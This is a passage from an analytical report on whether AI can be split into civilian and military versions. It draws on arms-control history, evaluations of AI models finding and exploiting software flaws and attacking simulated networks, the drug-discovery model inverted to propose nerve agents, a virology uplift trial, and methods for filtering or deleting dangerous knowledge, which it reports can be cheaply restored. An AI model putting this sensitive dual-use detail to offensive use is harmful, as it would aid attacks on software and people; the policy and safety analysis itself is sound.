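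Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which made 29 cases. Long-range rockets are one of the five. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

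Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in space technology than in nuclear technology. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections would risk exposing sensitive information about American satellites.

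By their own count, 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. The same two people rated the technologies and judged the outcomes, which makes this result less impressive. Chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have identical ratings: hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces, and widely used by civilians. Yet chemistry is in the same group as nuclear technology, where inspection succeeded, and biology is in the dead zone, where inspection failed. This suggests that the outcomes may have influenced the grouping. Motor vehicles also count as strong support, although there may have been little reason to limit them.

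War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses the framework to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. But the article adds that negotiations also broke down over political disputes about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The framework explains the obstacles to a treaty more convincingly than it predicts whether one will succeed.

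### Is nuclear technology separable?

Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all four of their tests, and they quote American officials who reached similar conclusions in the 1960s. A 1963 intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Five years later, the State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be closest to a bomb.

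Other writers describe nuclear technology as separable. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) argues that civilian reactors use low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can monitor the level of enrichment. He calls AI completely inseparable because the same models, training methods and hardware serve civilian and military purposes.

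The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Dasdan is concerned with material, while Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with plants and whole programmes as they appear to a rival government. Dasdan is right that the material is separable in the sense that an instrument can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is and tell 4% from 90%. The plant that produced a 4% sample can't be classified this way, because it can enrich the uranium further, and two-thirds or more of the work of reaching 90% is done by the time it reaches 4%. Measuring enrichment also requires someone inside the plant. An American official pointed out in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear facility from outside but could not usually tell what went on in it.

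Measurement can therefore separate civilian from military work only where inspectors have access, and states granted that access partly because the nuclear field was narrow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but let them produce fissile material if the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect it. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry for the Soviet Union. In Vaynman and Volpe's reading of the records, the officials mentioned no danger to anything outside the nuclear programme. A rival learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft from touring an enrichment plant.

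### Why nuclear secrecy has been manageable

Vaynman and Volpe write about treaties, but part of their argument also applies to secrecy laws. A government can make nearly a whole subject secret without doing too much harm if few people outside that subject need it. The Restricted Data category hampered companies that wanted to build reactors, but farms, banks and most factories could carry on without knowing how to enrich uranium. If nuclear technology had been as widely used as motor vehicles, the same law would have done far more harm, even if military and civilian uses had been no harder to tell apart.

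The scarcity of nuclear material also helped. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see this as the biggest difference between nuclear science and language models. They argue that plutonium and uranium are rare, regulated and internationally monitored, and that turning them to harm takes a complex government effort, whereas private companies and even individual researchers can develop language models. Someone who obtains a secret bomb design still has to find the material, which gives the authorities another chance to stop them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), detectors can find nuclear material at borders because it is radioactive, but they can't find the computing chips that some people propose to control instead.

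For some years governments also held most of the expertise. In 1946 the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* named knowledge, from pure theory to practical know-how, as one element of the American monopoly. The know-how was probably harder to pass on than the theory. James Frank, the Livermore designer, thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb but that understanding was much harder to transfer. A weapons programme needs engineers who have learned by practice, and most such engineers then worked for a government that could vet them and keep them quiet.

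None of these barriers has been complete. Inspectors mostly missed a large secret programme in Iraq until 1991, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran an illicit network that supplied nuclear technology to other countries. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that secrecy about basic bomb design did less to keep the number low than the shortage of material, at least against governments that could hire good physicists.

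The balance may also change. Allison and Herzog expect language models to supply some of the practical expertise that would-be nuclear states lack, and 3D printing to make parts that export controls now restrict. They think detection is probably still ahead of the technologies that aid proliferation. Their model of the race between the two starts from index numbers they chose themselves, and they present it as a way to organise the problem rather than a forecast.

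### What the framework implies for AI

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Governments would refuse, because armed forces and companies would be using AI in so many other systems that they would fear revealing how those work. This would put AI in the dead zone, along with cyber weapons.

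The prediction goes beyond their evidence. They left out of their data any technology that only enables or improves other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so it is unlike most of the cases they tested. They excluded these technologies because, they argued, states have little to gain from limiting them. That may not hold for AI if governments come to see some models as dangerous in themselves. But the practical difficulty they describe would remain, because a government checking a rival's model would still have to look inside it.

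They suggest that states could agree on rules about behaviour instead of possession. A country could then detect a violation by its effects, without inspecting anyone's software. They acknowledge that the country could respond only after the damage had been done.

Other researchers leave more room for differences between AI systems. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which applies the same framework to general-purpose models, distinguishability is generally low but varies considerably. It is especially low early in development, when the same data, algorithms and computing power could serve either purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a proposal by Hickey to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, so that compliance with future treaties could be verified. The history of long-range missiles and space rockets offers some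 encouragement, since the two became distinguishable within about a decade. However, this happened because they served different purposes, and nobody had designed them to differ for the sake of a treaty.

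## Why do AI capabilities not come in separate civilian and military versions?

Makers of general-purpose AI models have mostly wanted one model that does many jobs, so they train it on a very broad range of data. The resulting skills are useful to civilians, soldiers and criminals without any change to the model. Missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart because their makers wanted different things from them.

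### How training produces general skills

A language model first learns by predicting how passages of text continue. Training adjusts the weights, w, to make the average error as small as possible:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a passage, yᵢ is the text that followed it, ℓ measures how bad the model's guess was, and N is the number of passages. The model uses the same weights for every passage, so training favours changes that improve its guesses on many kinds of text.

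Keeping track of how much memory a program has set aside, and how much it is about to use, helps an AI model predict the next line of code. The same skill is useful for textbook exercises, repairs and attacks, because many attacks make a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. The training objective does not take into account how people will later use the skill.

Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and carry out longer tasks, such as changing a program, running it and reading the error messages. Learning to persist through such tasks makes a model better at programming, and would also make it better at breaking into computer systems.

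By the time someone uses the model, its weights w are fixed and only the input x changes. The same weights that produce a repair for one user may produce an attack for another who asks for one. The user supplies the purpose, and the request doesn't always reveal it, since "check this program for flaws" reads the same whether the sender owns the program or wants to break into it.

Alan Hickey of OpenAI applies this reasoning to armed forces in *The GPT Dilemma*. He argues that general-purpose models cost less to adapt to a new field than narrow ones do. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. He cites GPT-4 as evidence that skills carry over, because it could navigate a map and draw pictures in a typesetting language without being trained to do either. He offers the military examples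 as illustrations and did not test them, and an army would presumably want much more work done on a customer-service model before relying on it.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker are more sceptical that AI models are general. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that neural networks cannot solve tasks that their training data don't cover, and that this is why AI companies retrain commercial models on military data for armed forces. In their view, the software and chips behind AI are ordinary, and systems differ because of their data.

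The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Public writing about programming includes a great deal about security flaws, so a model trained on it can learn to attack software even if its developer didn't plan this. But the disagreement matters for policy. If a dangerous skill depends on a small, recognisable part of the data, a developer might be able to leave that part out, but removing the obviously dangerous texts would achieve much less if the skill depends on general competence at programming.

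A general skill also becomes harmful in different ways in different fields. In software security, defenders and attackers do the same thing when they look for a flaw. In drug design, a user can take a tool meant for avoiding poisons and use it to find them. In virology, a vaccine developer and an attacker may have mostly the same knowledge but apply it differently.

### Software flaws: the same act for both sides

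The best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says the company "did not explicitly train" the model to attack software. It attributes this skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model better at repairing software.

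This is a company's account of its own model, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The word "explicitly" rules out a deliberate effort to teach these skills, but the data may still have contained security material.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, offers some indirect evidence that AI models' attack skills grow out of their programming skills. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives a February estimate that the length of security tasks leading models could do reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. For software tasks in general, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The rates would be similar if attack skills grew out of programming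 skills, but they could also be similar if companies had trained hard on both, so the comparison doesn't settle where the skills came from.

Little in the process Anthropic's researchers used to search for software flaws is specific to attackers. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration attack. A second copy of the model checked whether the reported bug was real and important. Professional reviewers later examined 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

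One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A computer receiving data confirms which pieces have arrived by sending back a range of numbers. OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. This was usually harmless, but if the start was extremely far from the expected value, a later calculation overflowed, and the system treated the number as both below one limit and above a higher one. It then ran code that should have been unreachable, and crashed. As with the PHP flaw, the same explanation helps people repair the software and attack it. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other problems.

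A rule that let models find flaws but not turn them into working attacks, which security researchers call exploits, would draw the line one step later. Models' abilities seemed to divide there too, but only for a short time. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The apparent bias towards defence had been a stage in the models' development, which lasted only until about the time Anthropic announced its next model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build complete attacks from flaws had concerned them most.

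Others have checked parts of this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), most of which measured exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for such work, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

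Defenders also use exploits to prove that flaws are real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. Two companies that used it, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which ones to fix. If a developer managed to remove this skill, the model would also be less useful to defenders.

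Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test of how quickly Mythos could turn published repairs into attacks. Anthropic's researchers gave it flaws disclosed in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Mythos produced its first demonstration attack on the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of 21 flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also turned 18 Firefox repairs into eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. Most real attacks use known flaws that the target hasn't yet patched, so a model this fast gives organisations less time to install a repair.

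Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is reasonable, but it concerns who will benefit most and gives no way to separate defensive uses from offensive ones.

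### Tests on a simulated network

A real attack on a company takes many steps, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

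In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
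| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion, because people who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 had often seen results for the earlier version. According to Epoch AI, the organisations in Anthropic's programme received the stronger version. Anthropic released a modestly better successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June.

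These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

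Models from more than one company have this skill. GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", and in July 2026 AISI published results for open-weight models on the same network. It found that they trailed the leading models by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. The comparison covered progress only up to February, and AISI warned that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps. Still, if these skills follow from general improvement, other developers should reach them by making better general models, even if they don't aim to.

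### Drug design: a tool pointed the other way

The best-known chemical example is older and involves a narrow tool, not a general-purpose model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used AI to propose molecules that might become medicines. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), a conference asked the company to talk about how such technology could be misused. Its researchers had given the question little thought, and they decided to try such misuse on a computer.

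Some drug-discovery software proposes molecules, scores them and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. It normally deducts points for predicted toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a fourth colleague, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made any of them. The researchers ended the experiment and locked the results away, according to *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*.

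The change was small because the two goals need the same information. A program can steer away from poisons only if it can predict which molecules are poisonous, and removing that ability would make the search for medicines more dangerous. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company had already used the software to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, in order to treat diseases such as Alzheimer's.

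In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. He has a point, since a group that wants a chemical weapon does not need a new one. The experiment also produced only predictions, and a predicted poison may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much better people would do a harmful task with the tool than without it. But it did show that a specialised civilian model can have a harmful use very close to its intended one, so making models narrower would not always make them safer.

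### Virology: shared knowledge and the work of the laboratory

People who develop vaccines need to know how viruses grow, what makes them more or less dangerous, and why experiments with them fail. An attacker would want to know many of the same things. Language models have learned a lot of this from scientific writing. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that leading models in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one large benchmark, though it adds that the benchmark measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

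The gap between the two can be large, because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far models could close that gap. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

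Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together stood in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

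Four people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Nine successes in total were too few for a more precise estimate of how models affected people's chances of completing all three tasks.

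Results on the separate tasks showed some signs of a benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so this is weak evidence of a modest effect.

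The conversation records help explain why the effect was not larger. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to value the models' help less, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

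The trial is good evidence that models with strong benchmark scores did not turn novices into capable virologists in the summer of 2025, but it cannot show what newer models would do. A better model might stop getting DNA sequences wrong, and in the Firefox tests a success rate near zero rose quickly. However, a model can do all the work of a software attack itself on computers, while in this trial a person still had to keep the cells alive. The trial also tested novices working alone, so it has little bearing on trained scientists or on the state weapons programmes that Hersman worries about.

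### Systems built for one purpose

Some AI systems are recognisably military, such as Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, targeting systems used in the war in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues note that none of these is a general-purpose model, and argue that their unreliable use of personal data contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. They also criticise debates about dual use for concentrating on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglecting targeting and surveillance, for which armed forces already use AI.

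An inspector with access to such a system could probably recognise it as military, because it would hold data on people and places under surveillance, output possible targets and connect to other military equipment. *The GPT Dilemma* also allows that some capabilities may be purely military or purely civilian, with many in between. Hickey points out that turning a civilian model into a military system can require special hardware, testing under military conditions and links to existing defence systems. Distinguishability can therefore be fairly high for a finished weapon system even when it is low for the model inside.

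Commercial models are weakening this exception. By 2024 armed forces were testing Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, which both use general-purpose models, for battlefield assessment and planning. A general-purpose model adapted with military data may be distinctive, but most of its skill comes from the same training as the civilian version. Khlaaf and colleagues add that commercial models have been trained on a great deal of personal data collected for advertising, and that this data can also help an army find people.

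One proposal is to remove personal data from commercial models' training data and keep military systems entirely separate from those models. Governments could then create distinct military versions, and the separation might limit how far commercial AI spreads surveillance and targeting. The proposal would do little to prevent software attacks, because a civilian model would still need to be able to identify software flaws to repair them.

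## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model?

If developers could train a model without its dangerous knowledge, AI would have something like a civilian version. The nuclear precedent is denatured uranium, which works as reactor fuel but not in a bomb unless someone enriches it. Researchers have already built models that lack knowledge of a chosen subject but otherwise perform about as well. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to restore that knowledge and whether developers can separate it from useful knowledge.

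### Filtering, unlearning and localisation

Data filtering happens before training. Software scores each document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted subject. The developer removes every document that scores above a threshold and trains the model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects text on the unwanted subject and on other subjects, then trains the model further so that it gets worse at the unwanted subject and stays as good at the others. This takes much less computation than training a new model, but it tends to hide knowledge without erasing it, and a little retraining often brings it back.

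Knowledge localisation confines a subject to a small group of weights that the developer can delete later. In the notation used earlier, the weights w are divided into a group to keep, w_k, and a group to delete, w_d. Ordinary training shifts all of them slightly after each example:

w ← w − η∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ records how the error ℓ would change with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed this rule according to the label on each piece of text:

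- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only w_d.
- Text confidently labelled as something else changes only w_k. The computer sets w_d to zero while it processes this text, so the model learns to manage without those weights.
- Unlabelled text changes both groups.

After training, the developer sets w_d to zero for good.

Localisation works better than filtering when some of the dangerous text is unlabelled. Once labelled examples have made w_d, the weights to be deleted, useful for a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes w_d too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left about 144 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of the Spanish text unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted w_d, the model was only as good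 at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included about one million tokens of Spanish.

### "Deep Ignorance"

The largest public test of filtering on a language model is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI (an open research group), AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to prevent the models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

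The researchers made a list of suspicious terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller final batch. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final batch and restored some of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

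The result was hard to measure because a model can beat chance on the standard test without knowing the subject. Each question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a version that never showed the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

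The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid an unlearning method called circuit breaking.

In absolute terms, this resistance is small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filter costs less than $100. That assumes someone already has suitable text to retrain on. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They released their models but withheld the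 documents they had filtered out.

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a summary of a paper containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and retraining together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, raises the same problem for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the facts without the model. Their reply is fair for isolated facts but weaker if the hard part is understanding them.

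### Anthropic's filter and the deletable weights

Anthropic tried filtering on a broader subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared models trained with and without the filter, and described their size only as medium. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its lead over guessing:

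(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model did barely better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and filtering left two-thirds of it. Filtering did not significantly harm the model's general knowledge, prose or programming. Stricter settings mainly damaged its knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would reverse the effect.

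Chen and colleagues also found it hard to specify what the filter should look for. In trials on invented documents, the best judge of harm was a large model following written instructions. Running that model on all the training data was too expensive, so they used a smaller model and tried the large one as a second check on what the smaller one flagged. With this second check, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the invented ones.

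Shilov and colleagues, some of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared localisation with filtering and unlearning. They used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and chose biology (3.7% of the text) as the subject to remove. After removing biology by each method, they retrained the model until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never had biology removed.

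| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Localisation | 92 million tokens |

Localisation matched the stricter filter while preserving more of the neighbouring sciences. But it slowed the learning of everything else, as if the model had received 5% or 6% less training. Biology on Wikipedia is also a much larger and less dangerous subject than weapons, and the model was very small by current standards.

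In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, extended localisation to several subjects at once. They gave a model of 800 million weights four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rare programming language Lisp. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training data. The developer can switch the modules on in any combination, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

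Roland and colleagues scored each version against a model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as the full model did 60% of the way through training. Switching off a module lowered the score about as much as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with a small amount of retraining. In the same test, retraining mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. When only half the data had labels, localisation lowered the scores on unwanted subjects to 0.60, while filtering lowered them only to 0.85.

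### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a biology model trained on DNA instead of text. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and *ViroBench* (2026) lists versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion weights. Anyone can download it. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. The model then did badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, which seemed to show that the exclusion had worked.

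In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well it held up in the version with 7 billion weights. They restored part of the missing ability by retraining the model with modest computing power and public data. The restored ability extended readily to close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but much less to more distant ones. The model also contained some useful information about viruses before any retraining, presumably because viral proteins have much in common with other proteins.

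Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they could not say exactly how much the exclusion had removed or how much retraining restored. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries. It made the models worse at viral proteins but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

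Filtering damaged viral predictions more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. But in the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the performance lost in predicting protein sequences.

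Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. Based on figures from Maiwald and colleagues, this was under 0.5% of the computing used in the original training. Reactor fuel, by comparison, has already had about two-thirds to three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. A filtered model is therefore much closer to an unfiltered one than reactor fuel is to weapons-grade uranium, and the remaining work can be done on a rented computer instead of in an enrichment plant. However, these tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody has established how such predictions translate into an ability to cause harm.

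### Does removal work better in larger models?

Filtering a subject out of the training text leaves a wider gap in the knowledge of larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They report that their largest models would need roughly 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine from the remaining text as from the unfiltered text. Roland and colleagues also saw the gap widen with size, in models of up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn the general patterns of language, which any text can supply, while larger ones also learn the details of each subject.

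The 7,000-fold figure applies to a model that never gets the missing text. Someone who has the text can restore the model's knowledge of the subject with far less effort, as the protein models show. The effort required rose with the size of those models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle in much larger ones. That is an extrapolation, because the models in all these experiments were far smaller than the leading ones.

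It is also unclear how accurate the labels have to be. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each document, so a few that the filter misses could teach them something dangerous. Rathi and Radford found that filtering could work despite labelling errors if the developer used enough computing power for training.

### Which subjects can developers separate?

A developer can remove a subject only to the extent that the model cannot learn it from the text that remains. None of these works states this rule exactly, but their results fit it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viruses, such as those that infect humans, the protein model got worse mainly on the viral families they had removed. A protein model therefore seems to learn about a family mostly from that family's own data.

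The results were very different for children's stories. In a preliminary experiment, Roland and colleagues filtered out stories on certain topics, such as aliens or deadlines. The models still averaged 0.78 on the missing topics, because a story about a deadline uses much the same language as any other story.

When researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge. Their explanation suggests, though this is an inference, that filtering would also work poorly for general skills such as programming. These skills require knowledge, but it is spread over millions of ordinary documents.

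Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest subject to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. The detailed designs are rare, specific and mostly secret already, so they should not be in the training data. Roland and colleagues' result for nuclear physics is encouraging, although they removed research papers on the whole field and did not test weapon design. A model that kept general physics and engineering might still work out some of the design, as the young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment did from public sources, but anyone building the weapon would still need the plutonium.

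Biology falls in between. Facts about particular viruses are specific enough to remove, and removing them from language models and protein models did little damage to the models' other abilities. But most of the genetic data are public, so they are easy to put back. Removing facts about viruses would also leave knowledge of ordinary laboratory skills, such as growing cells, that attackers and other biologists both use.

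Software attacks are the hardest case. Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, but it held research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Ordinary programs in the common languages stayed in the main part of the model. The experiment shows that a developer can delete much of the academic literature on security, but not whether this would make the model any worse at finding flaws.

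There is good reason to doubt that a filter could remove a model's ability to attack software without also removing its ability to fix it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software to its general ability with code. A model that knew nothing about range checks and overflows could not find the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but it also could not repair that flaw or write safe code. A filter could still leave out rare facts, such as how an obscure industrial control system works, and that might protect a few targets. No published experiment has removed the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to fix it, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap heavily.

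### What removal costs legitimate researchers

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does the most harm to people who study it for good reasons. A vaccine researcher who downloads Evo 2 gets a model that is poor at the viruses that make people ill. Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that when the small language model in "Deep Ignorance" was set to catch 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. It would also remove the other 56%, much of which is probably ordinary biology.

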